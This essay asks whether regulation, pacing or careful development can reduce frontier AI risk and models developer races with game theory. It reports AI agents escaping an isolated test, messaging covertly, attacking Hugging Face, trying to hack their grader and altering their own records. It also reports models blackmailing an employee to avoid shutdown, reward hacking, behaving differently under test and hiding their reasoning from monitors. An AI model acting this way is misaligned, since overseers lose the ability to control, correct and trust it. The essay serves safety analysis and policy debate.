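# Whether regulation or careful development can reduce the danger from advanced AI, and whether developers will proceed regardless

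## What is the disagreement about?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A developer makes one by training a very large neural network on text, images and computer code (pretraining), then training it further to follow instructions and complete tasks. By late 2026 these models also work as agents, which plan, use other software and pursue a task for hours, alone or in large groups. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *AI #196* that Anthropic's model Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge have proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers dating from 1859.

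A frontier developer is a company or state project that builds models at or near this level. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google lead. Mowshowitz's *AI #195* lists Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini Neon among their newest models in November 2026. Elon Musk's xAI and Chinese companies such as Zhipu and Moonshot compete with them. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's estimate that the American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A leader that stopped for half a year could therefore lose its lead.

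### The dangers in dispute

The strongest warnings are about loss of control. Alignment means making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend, including in situations they did not foresee. A capable system with poor alignment might do serious harm before anyone could stop it. Between May and July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents in an isolated software environment when some of them found unexpected ways to communicate, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI worked out what had happened only afterwards. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, points out that the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that graded them. Nobody was hurt, but he fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group with the same faults could spread a network of hijacked computers across the whole internet.

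In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) distinguish between human extinction, an irreversible collapse of civilisation, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, and say that each step towards any of these needs its own evidence. By that standard, the Hugging Face case is good evidence that agents can break out of a test and that their developer can fail to notice, but much weaker evidence that such a system could defeat a determined effort to shut it down.

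People with bad aims can misuse a model even if the model's own aims are sound. The usual fears are cyberattacks and biological weapons. Digital Trends' *Anthropic wants everyone to take a chill pill* relays a Washington Post report that militants in northern Yemen used Claude's coding tools while writing guidance software for rockets. Claude blocked many of the requests but let some through, and the group failed to develop the weapons.

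Advanced AI could disrupt the economy and politics even if every system worked as its maker intended. The examples in Grey and Segerie's *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) include mass unemployment, the concentration of power in a few hands, and so much generated content that truth becomes hard to tell from fiction.

All of these relate to the prospect of superintelligence, AI that exceeds human ability in nearly all domains. Developers might reach it through recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its own successors and so may speed up progress.

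### The argument that the danger can be made small

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejects the picture of AI as a throw of dice with a fixed chance of disaster. His view rests on premises that one can write out as follows:

1. How dangerous AI is depends on how people build and govern it.
2. Measures that make the danger small exist already, or researchers can find them in time.
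3. Competition, agreement or law can bind every developer that matters to those measures.

If all of these hold, people can have the technology with little of the danger.

Few participants deny that choices affect the danger. A model's usefulness to an attacker depends partly on its developer's safeguards, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems. It is far less clear whether adequate measures will exist for much stronger systems. Amodei believes that safe development is possible and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Mowshowitz complains that he asserts this more than he argues for it. Evan Hubinger, a leading safety researcher at Anthropic, said in September 2026 that the company had not yet solved how to align superintelligent AI and was not close to doing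 so. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%.

Anthropic was founded in the hope of starting a "race to the top", in which rivals copy the safeguards of a successful safety-minded company. Amodei asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he writes that those companies then take more interest in the practice. This is his own account of his company's influence. He also concedes that the method works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the field. Mowshowitz is more critical, concluding that Anthropic pulls its rivals into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards better safeguards. Amodei no longer relies on example alone and now asks for legislation.

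### The argument that development will go on anyway

The opposing argument also has premises:

1. Safety measures cost a developer speed.
2. Rivals gain when one developer bears that cost and they do not.
3. Some developers want the result whatever the danger.
4. A warning changes neither the rivals' gain nor those developers' aims.

It follows that developers will keep moving quickly despite any warnings. Someone can accept this and still agree with Amodei that careful work reduces the danger. The disagreement is about whether anything can make all developers careful.

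The premises about cost and rivalry have support from the companies themselves. Amodei wrote of "costly delays" when Anthropic held back models in the autumn of 2026, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mint's opinion article *Data-centre slowdown* suggests that companies race because each believes the first fully self-improving model will put its maker permanently ahead, their leaders do not trust one another with such power, they fear China, and they partly enjoy the thrill. According to the article, any lead is unlikely to last, since followers have repeatedly overtaken leaders. But companies can still race for a lasting lead even if they are wrong to believe in one.

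The disagreement involves two arguments about why developers would proceed regardless. A developer who fears AI may still build it quickly because others will, and would welcome a rule that slowed everyone. A developer who wants superintelligence regardless of the consequences would build it even without rivals, and only enforcement would restrain it. Evidence that developers have one of these motives does not show that they have the other.

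The premise about warnings looks weakest, because a warning can work by persuading people who don't build AI. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun describes how public anger about data centres merged with alarm over the Hugging Face attack during August and September 2026 and turned into a movement for regulation. Voters and legislators can change what a company gains by cutting corners, even if its managers ignore every warning.

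### Three meanings of "regardless"

"Developers will proceed regardless" can mean that they will ignore warnings, that no developer will slow down alone, or that no law or agreement could restrain them. These claims can be true or false separately, and different evidence bears on each.

A test of whether developers heed warnings would compare their actions before and after a warning, giving most weight to actions that required some sacrifice. Public agreement requires little. There was plenty of it in September 2026, after the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon resigned with a warning that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and Amodei then called for a slower pace. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, said he agreed, according to The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Musk also endorsed the call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls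 For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Amodei did change his mind, as he thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023. He attributes the change to faster progress and the Hugging Face incident, which suggests that events persuaded him where earlier appeals had not.

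A single costly delay refutes the claim that no developer will slow down alone, if the claim is taken literally. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. That delay does not refute the weaker claim that no developer will slow down alone for long enough to matter. Testing the weaker claim requires knowing how long such delays last compared with the company's lead, what rivals do meanwhile, and whether the company keeps to its decision under pressure from investors. Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, less than two weeks before it announced the delay.

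Whether a law or agreement could restrain developers depends on whether inspectors can detect a breach, whether penalties outweigh the gain, and whether governments want to act. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’*, writes that in June 2026 the American government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. If that is right, a government can stop a product that is already on sale. Secret training, or training abroad, is harder to stop. The commentator Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused a slowdown in September and that China's leadership dismissed the idea as a "Cold War playbook". Those refusals show what the two governments wanted that month, but they are weak evidence of what a law could achieve if the governments changed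 their minds.

The claims also have different implications for policy. If companies will not slow down alone because rivals would overtake them, that is a reason to write a rule that applies to all of them, and a reason for despair only if such rules cannot work either.

### What the proposed remedies would do

Careful development means continuing to build more capable AI, but only as fast as testing, security and alignment work can keep up, as when Anthropic decided in November 2026 to hold back general release of new frontier models until its safeguards caught up. Pacing goes further and deliberately limits how fast frontier capabilities improve, without stopping development. The six-week delay in pretraining is a small example from one company. A pause is a temporary halt to building more capable models, such as the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, called for in a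 2023 open letter. A ban is a legal prohibition on a class of AI systems. In October 2025 hundreds of public figures asked for a ban on superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and strong public support for building it. Ordinary regulation sets rules for particular products and uses, as the American Food and Drug Administration does when it supervises medical devices that contain AI.

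Sienicki and Sienicki offer a notation that helps to show how some of these differ. They write the gap between what AI can do and what people can control as

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t),

where C_AI stands for the consequential capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for the combined capacity of developers, institutions and governments to understand, constrain and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever the first term grows faster than the second. Safety research tries to speed up the growth of C_control. Pacing slows the growth of C_AI, and a pause would hold it still for a time if every developer complied. Neither quantity has an agreed measure, so the formula cannot say when a gap becomes dangerous.

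The lack of a measure also makes pacing difficult in practice. In the *ModelTalk* discussion, AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that nobody can measure the frontier, although he still preferred pacing to a pause. OpenAI has since proposed tracking perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text during pretraining. A limit on that score would give companies a number to check, but it would not directly limit what a model can do after later training turns it into an agent.

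### The view that the danger is overstated

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reject many of the assumptions behind both arguments. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed societies over decades. New methods have to be turned into products, and the products make little difference until people and organisations change how they work. Factories had electric dynamos for nearly 40 years before the benefits showed up in productivity. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. In a 2026 interview with Persuasion, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the change to take decades.

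They accept that capabilities will keep growing. In their view, people should prevent capable systems from acquiring power, using familiar engineering methods such as audits, monitoring, fail-safes and strict limits on what each system can reach. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero and further research might settle it. They do not oppose regulation. They write that races to cut corners on safety were common in steamboats, meatpacking and early aviation, and ended once regulators made companies bear the cost of poor safety.

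Their best argument is that restricting AI would itself do harm. To keep powerful AI in few hands, governments would have to control knowledge that is already widespread and training that keeps getting cheaper, so enforcement would have to become steadily more intrusive. Even if this worked, much of the economy would depend on a few models with the same flaws, defenders and outside researchers would lose access, and one leak could undo the scheme. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan add that governments can limit nuclear weapons by controlling enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable physical bottleneck. They think restriction can delay the danger by a few months at most. They favor spending on resilience instead, for instance by finding and repairing flaws in hospital and power-grid software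 and by screening orders for synthetic DNA, because such work is useful whether or not superintelligence arrives.

This is a serious objection to bans and licences, but a weaker one to careful development, which need not put AI in fewer hands. It also has gaps as an account of the danger. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in the 2026 essay that an attacker does not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, so slow adoption offers little protection against misuse. In their 2025 essay, they located risk mainly in deployment, but the Hugging Face break-in came from a developer's own tests. They also expected AI's role in AI research to grow gradually, whereas Amodei reports that this role has made progress drastically faster since the summer of 2026. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disputes their basic premises that diffusion must be slow,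 that progress has strict speed limits, and that control without alignment is enough. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that some of their own remedies, such as releasing models openly, could make a superintelligence harder to contain if they have misjudged what is coming.

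## How could careful development make advanced AI less dangerous?

Careful development takes more time, and that time makes AI safer only if developers use it. They can use it to find faults during training, test a model before release, protect it from theft, and prepare defences before dangerous abilities spread.

Many faults begin in training. In reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, a model attempts tasks, an automatic grader scores the attempts, and high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. If the model cheats and the grader misses it, the model learns to cheat more often, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer in a hurry may not notice, because the score still rises. With more time, the developer can read samples of the model's work, find the task that rewards cheating, fix it and train again.

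Before release, a developer can try to get the model to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, and can put it in invented situations where it would benefit from misconduct. If the results are bad, the developer can train the model further, add filters or decide not to release it. Amodei writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well its developers can look inside it and whether they are willing, or legally required, to hold it back when something looks wrong.

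These measures do little good if someone steals the model. A thief who copies its weights, the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's filters and train away its refusals. Much of the work during Anthropic's six-week delay concerns this danger. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company has built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models, is replacing outside software with its own, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. That figure is better evidence of the company's effort than of its current security, which depends on the flaws that remain.

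People outside the leading company also need time to build defences. Until rivals catch up, those who maintain essential software have a chance to repair the flaws that the company's newest model can find. After that, others will have a model that can find the same flaws. Amodei expects AI systems to be among the best tools for repairing them.

### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

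In *Existential Risks* (2002), the philosopher Nick Bostrom generalized the idea behind such defences as differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. Bostrom doubted that people could permanently block a feasible technology, but thought they could influence which ones came first. For example, vaccines and sensors should come before new biological weapons.

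Suppose a model capable of causing a catastrophe would arrive in 2028 and adequate safeguards in 2030, leaving the world exposed for two years. Delaying the model by one year would halve the exposure, but only if the safeguards still arrived in 2030. If safety researchers need the newest models to make progress, the delay would also hold up the safeguards and reduce the exposure by much less.

In his September 2026 essay, Amodei argues that a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because developers could not have put the extra time to much use. The models of that year could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or cheating. He compares studying their alignment risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can act as agents, deceive and cheat, so researchers can watch these faults appear and try to correct them. He believes that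 spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong.

The argument about 2023 is stronger for alignment research than for the other uses of time. Securing model weights, drafting laws and screening orders for synthetic DNA didn't require a capable agent to study, so an earlier start on them would probably have helped. The claim about the present is a judgement about how quickly alignment research can advance and how far its results will apply to stronger models, and experiments can test parts of it.

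AI can now do some safety research, which strengthens the case for careful development. In Anthropic's *Automated researchers can reliably mitigate alignment failures* (2026), Claude worked on ten kinds of failure, one at a time, including deception and the leaking of private information. It searched the literature, proposed methods and training data, and trained models. For all ten, it found fixes that improved scores on public tests without making the models less capable. An extra month may therefore allow more safety research than it did in 2023. But AI also speeds up work on capabilities, so the gain depends on how a company divides its models' work between the two.

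### Does alignment training carry over to new situations?

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so extra development time will help much only if lessons taught in one setting affect behaviour in others. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), a study at Anthropic, tested whether they do.

Kutasov and colleagues started from a known failure of Claude 4 models, which sometimes tried to blackmail an employee in an invented scenario. The model, working as an agent, learned that the employee was about to shut it down and that he was having an affair. They concluded that Anthropic's safety training was at fault, because it consisted almost entirely of chat conversations and did not cover agents that use tools. In situations outside that training, the model seemed to fall back on patterns from the text it was first trained on, including science fiction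 about disobedient machines. In one of the scenarios, it behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude.

The researchers then trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different material and measured how often each copy took a harmful action, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They measured the training text in tokens, which are words or parts of words.

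| Added training | Amount of text | Harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | none | 22% |
| Good conduct in dilemmas similar to the tests | about 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that reason about ethics | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| A larger set of those reasoned answers | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

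The last result is the most important for Amodei's case because the training changed what Claude did when it faced a dilemma itself, even though in the training conversations it only advised a person who faced one. This model also did better on a separate automated audit of a wider range of misconduct. The result depended heavily on the quality of the advice. The researchers had Claude rewrite each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When they skipped this step, the rate of harmful actions rose to 19%.

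In another experiment, they trained a model on documents about the constitution and on stories in which AIs behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents also persisted through later reinforcement learning, which could have undone them.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), most of them from Anthropic or its fellowship programme, found a similar effect in models made by another company. They trained the models on texts explaining a set of values before giving them examples of good behaviour. In scenarios where the models faced shutdown, the rate of harmful actions fell from 54% to 7% for the openly available Qwen3-32B and from 68% to 5% for Qwen2.5-32B, according to The Decoder's *AI models follow their values better when they first learn why*. Li and colleagues did not test whether the improvement survives reinforcement learning, and they studied only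 one form of misalignment.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that training a model on dilemmas built to resemble its tests can make the results misleading. After Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way, the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had received the broader training. A company that trained on its own tests could get an excellent score and no longer be able to use those tests to detect misbehavior.

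Lindsey (2026), also at Anthropic, is more pessimistic. He works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a neural network. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, he writes that alignment training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues show that some training carries over, mainly in small and medium-sized models, while Lindsey, writing seven months later, describes what usually happens. Together they suggest that developers can find methods that generalise but cannot yet count on a given method to do so, and finding out takes repeated experiments. That supports taking more time, but a year or two might not be enough.

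Some safety methods also become less effective as models improve. Developers catch much misconduct by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has likewise found GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor in this way than GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers are developing tools that inspect a model's internal activity directly, but if capabilities improve faster than those tools, developers could understand their newest models less well than their older ones, even while spending more on safety.

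### What went wrong at OpenAI in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, is the best-documented failure of care at a frontier developer. The developer, OpenAI, gave its account in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from the safety group Redwood Research examined records at OpenAI's offices for six days and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

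In May 2026, OpenAI was training research models it did not intend to release. It had tried to keep many of the agents apart and off the internet, but some found flaws in a software service they shared and used the service to leave messages for each other and get online. An internal team noticed signs of the messages and the internet access in late May. On July 4, the agents' activity caused the service to fail. Security staff repaired it, which happened to erase the messages, but the leaders handling the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. OpenAI then resumed its tests.

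The ExploitGym test measured how well agents could attack flawed software. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of its 898 tasks, and some tasks were impossible. When agents could not solve a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, and they soon found a new way to exchange messages. According to Wijk and colleagues, about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face, where they gained control of servers and obtained some private data.

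The agents attacked mainly to learn how the automatic grader worked. They already knew how to produce the required answers, but believed the grader would also check whether they had obtained them properly. OpenAI's version did not check this, so the attack could not have improved their scores. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to join. One stopped because it had no permission, then carried on after another agent posted "GO". Of the 533 agents already using the message board when the attack began, more than 90% quickly joined in.

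Hugging Face announced the intrusion on July 16. OpenAI's monitoring produced an alert only on July 19, when agents were breaking into the company's internal systems. OpenAI's staff connected the two events the next day, almost a week after the attack on Hugging Face had ended.

Several of the lapses were ordinary. OpenAI had systems that read agents' chains of thought for signs of misconduct, but it did not run them on these tests. It had also switched off safeguards that its customers' models have, to measure what the agents could do. In a later experiment, the instructions and controls used in ChatGPT made agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during the same test. Staff had seen early warnings but failed to pass them to the right people. OpenAI also found that a training run that contributed to the main model involved had rewarded complex cheating, which increased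 during the run.

This is good evidence for part of Amodei's case. Measures OpenAI already had would probably have made the attack much less likely, and using them would have cost little compared with the damage. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted security staff more than a day before agents entered Hugging Face's systems. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its detection of exactly this behaviour after learning what had happened. But the attack was not entirely due to neglect, because OpenAI had tested the isolated environment and the agents got out through flaws nobody had known about.

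The outside investigation confirms the agents' conduct better than it confirms OpenAI's explanation of the lapses. Its agreed scope excluded the earlier training, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards and the quality of OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could remove non-public information, but the investigators say nothing important to their conclusions is missing, apart from exceptions they mark. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis. They stand by their findings but admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future.

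The investigators also found that at least 20% of the agents whose records they examined showed interest in altering those records, and about 7% succeeded in small ways. These agents wanted to fool the automatic grader, and the investigators saw no sign that they meant to deceive people. Still, a company that relies on such records to supervise its agents has to make sure the agents cannot change them.

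OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning on its newest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned run was still on hold. It now requires monitoring of reasoning whenever models at or above the level of GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluations. Staff must pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that one of the most severe alerts is a false alarm. The case for careful development is that companies should use extra time to make changes like these before an accident, whereas OpenAI made them after one. Cotra, one of the outside investigators, writes on her blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last.

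### When tests cannot say whether a model is safe

Every use of extra time depends on measurement. A developer has to know whether a repair worked, whether a model is too dangerous to release, and when it is safe to continue, but tests for these things are often inconclusive.

In February 2026, when Anthropic announced the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments, it said its tests for biological weapons risk had become ambiguous. Earlier models knew too little biology to be much help to an attacker, and quick tests could show this. Newer models do well on those tests, so Anthropic can no longer use them to argue that the risk is low. But the tests don't prove that the risk is high either, because a model that answers questions well may still be of limited help to someone doing difficult laboratory work. Anthropic supported a longer trial in a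 real laboratory, but the results were also ambiguous. Such trials are slow enough that more powerful models may be available by the time they finish.

A developer that doesn't know whether a model is dangerous can treat it as dangerous, as Anthropic did in May 2025 when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections without having established that the model needed them. It can also treat the model as safe until someone shows otherwise. Extra protections cost money and may annoy legitimate users, but assuming safety can leave a dangerous model on sale. When rivals are close behind, a company has a strong incentive to interpret unclear evidence in whatever way lets it proceed, and outsiders will find it hard to show that it was wrong.

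A further problem with alignment tests is that the model may notice them. OpenAI writes in *How we measure alignment* that it cannot put a model in every possible situation, so it relies on tests in more limited settings. A model that recognises a test may behave better or worse than it would in ordinary use. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about how they were being graded respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. A developer therefore cannot correct for this difference by assuming that a model behaves worse in real use than in tests.

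Imperfect tests can still help to compare models. In the same study, models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in use. That is enough to guide research, since a researcher mainly needs to know which of two methods works better. Deciding whether to release a model also requires some idea of how often it will fail and how badly. The ten fixes that Claude found have the same limitation. They reduced failures that the tests could detect, and Anthropic describes measuring success in alignment research as "enormously challenging".

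This weakens the whole case for careful development, because a promise to go only as fast as safety work allows means little if nobody can tell whether safety work has kept up. Developing better tests is therefore among the most valuable uses of extra time.

### Could any amount of care be enough?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that has warned about superintelligence for many years, think that no available degree of care would make superintelligence safe. Their argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) runs roughly as follows:

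1. Developers do not design a modern AI's aims. They adjust billions of numbers until the system performs well, and they do not understand how those numbers produce its behaviour.
2. Many different aims can produce good performance in training. A system may come to want things that merely accompanied success there, and pursue them in strange ways once it has more options.
3. A superintelligence with such aims would have reasons to take resources that people need and to prevent them from interfering, and it would be able to win.
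4. Developers can correct mistakes only in systems too weak to win. The first serious mistake in a stronger one would be final.

The example given for the second step is evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who left more offspring, yet the humans it produced invented contraception. The fourth step makes ordinary engineering a poor guide, because engineers usually learn from failures. Space probes and nuclear reactors have failed despite great care, and their designers understood the physics far better than AI developers understand their models.

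If this is right, Amodei's extra year or two would produce detailed knowledge of systems that cannot overpower anyone, and the methods might fail on the first system that could. The Hugging Face incident does not settle the question, since Yudkowsky and Soares can cite the agents that pursued a high score far beyond anything OpenAI had asked for, and Amodei can cite the monitors that nobody switched on.

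Mowshowitz makes a milder criticism of Amodei's position, which he summarises as the belief that operational excellence and a moderate amount of caution can bring the risk down to an acceptable level. He agrees that bad operations make things worse, but he doubts whether good operations can solve the remaining problems, and he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, he writes that if Anthropic's methods can solve the problems, the company has some poor practices to fix but could probably succeed, and that if the problems go well beyond those methods, the outlook is grim for everyone.

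Nobody knows how hard aligning AI is. Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025) that most current models were fairly well aligned, but he remained very worried about future ones. Models would be expected to behave well today if alignment were manageable, but also if the difficult part began only when they became more capable than the people supervising them.

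Defenders of careful development reply that developers have much more control than evolution did, because they can choose what a model reads, inspect its internal activity and train it again. The experiments by Kutasov and colleagues are evidence that this control can shape how a model behaves in unfamiliar situations. But they do not claim to have answered Yudkowsky and Soares. They write that aligning superintelligent AI remains unsolved, that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat where training rewards cheating, and that their audits cannot rule out a model choosing to do catastrophic harm.

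Another reply is that if capabilities rise in small steps from weak systems to strong ones, each model will resemble the one before, and developers can check whether a method still works before relying on it again. This reply holds as long as the steps stay small and the checks are reliable. Recursive self-improvement could make the steps larger, which is why Amodei wants limits on it, and ambiguous tests could make the checks unreliable. Even with small steps, a hidden fault would at some point become impossible to correct, and developers might not recognise that point when they reached it.

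Defenders can also argue that careful development is useful even if it would fail for superintelligence. Safeguards against terrorists and thieves work on current models, and better monitoring would help prevent another break-in. Extra time would also let researchers discover that the problem is too hard while there is still a chance to stop. Amodei has promised that Anthropic would stop in that case, but the company would need evidence clear enough to change its mind, and its biology tests suggest that such evidence can be hard to obtain.

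## Why would competitors who fear AI build it faster than they think safe?

Developers can know how to be careful and still rush, because care takes time that a rival can use to get ahead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he replied. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, said he would also prefer a joint pause, but that an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. *Racing to Ruin*, by the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026), starts from this exchange and uses a mathematical model to explain why coordination is hard.

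Models of AI races come from game theory, the study of choices whose results depend on what other people choose. They can show how people who would all rather go slowly may still all go fast, and what would have to change for them to slow down, but they can't be used to find out what anyone at a company wants.

### A race between two developers

Suppose two developers compete for a prize worth 10. Each decides whether to be careful or to rush, without knowing the other's choice. Rushing improves a developer's chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely, and after a disaster both get nothing. For now, also suppose that a rival's win is worth nothing to the loser. The numbers are invented.

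| This developer | Its rival | Chance of winning the race | Chance of disaster | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 50% | 5% | 4.75 |
| Rushes | Careful | 90% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Careful | Rushes | 10% | 20% | 0.8 |
| Rushes | Rushes | 50% | 35% | 3.25 |

Each payoff is the prize multiplied by the chance of winning and by the chance of avoiding disaster. A developer that rushes alone gets 10 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 7.2.

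Rushing raises a developer's payoff from 4.75 to 7.2 if the rival is careful, and from 0.8 to 3.25 if the rival rushes, so it is the better choice either way. But if both rush, each gets 3.25 instead of the 4.75 they would get if both were careful, and the chance of disaster is 35% instead of 5%. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It arises even though neither developer has misjudged the risk or wants a disaster. Exchanging promises would not help, because each developer would still gain by breaking its own.

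### What would make care the better choice?

The developers might not mind losing so much. Let v be the value to a developer of seeing its rival win safely. When both are careful, the rival wins safely 47.5% of the time. When the developer rushes alone, the rival does so only 8% of the time. Against a careful rival, care is then the better choice if

4.75 + 0.475v > 7.2 + 0.08v,

which is true once v is above about 6.2. The threshold against a rushing rival is the same. A developer would therefore have to value a rival's safe success at more than three-fifths of its own, which is unlikely if company leaders distrust one another with such power.

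A penalty for rushing can also change the result. Rushing gains a developer 2.45 in either case, so any expected penalty above 2.45 makes care the better choice. Each developer would then get 4.75 and incur no penalty, compared with 3.25 without the rule. This gives a company a selfish reason to ask for regulation that binds it as well as its rivals. The political economist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita makes this point in UChicago Harris (2026), an account of his research from the University of Chicago's policy school.

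Warnings work differently. Suppose they convince both developers that the chance of disaster is 60% if one rushes and 70% if both do. A developer that rushes alone now gets only 3.6, less than the 4.75 it would get if both were careful. But if its rival rushes, it gets 0.4 by being careful and 1.5 by rushing too. Each developer now does best by doing what the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a rabbit alone.

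With these numbers, a developer should be careful if it thinks its rival is more than about 49% likely to be careful. After the warning, an agreement would be worth keeping, but the developers still don't have one because each needs some assurance about the other. A milder warning would have changed nothing, because rushing against a careful rival is the better choice unless a developer believes that one developer's haste has more than a 47% chance of causing disaster.

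That threshold is high because disaster in the example is no worse than losing. In the online essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher treats disaster as far worse. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt once the chance of disaster passes 10%. The teacher concludes that an agreement between rivals is feasible at levels of risk that several company leaders already accept, and that verification is the hard part.

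### Does a worse disaster make developers more careful?

Even a terrible danger may not stop the race by itself. Suppose that in the original example a disaster also lowers each developer's payoff by 10. Both still rush, because each expects to lose 0.25 when both rush but would expect to lose 1.2 by being careful while the other rushed.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find the same pattern in a fuller model. In the model, firms divide resources between speed and safety while racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. When the number of firms exceeds a threshold, reaching AGI has a negative expected value, yet the firms keep racing. Wioletta Dziuda explains in the UChicago Harris account that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so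 it may as well take part and hope to win.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches the bleaker conclusion that developers race however large the catastrophe is, because the harm falls on all of them alike and so cancels out when each compares its options. But the harm cancels out only if one developer's restraint doesn't change the chance of disaster. In the invented example, restraint does change it, because each developer that rushes adds 15 percentage points. If a disaster's harm to each developer were greater than about 16 on the example's scale, both would be careful whatever the other did. If the rival were going to cause the disaster anyway, restraint would not help and the harm would cancel out. A company's belief that others will build dangerous AI regardless can therefore weaken its reason to be careful, even if it takes the danger seriously.

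### Is it safer to know how close a rival is?

In *Racing to the precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built an early model of an AI race that many later papers cite. Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so a less capable team can win by skimping on safety. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. If μ is large, capability affects who wins more than risk-taking does.

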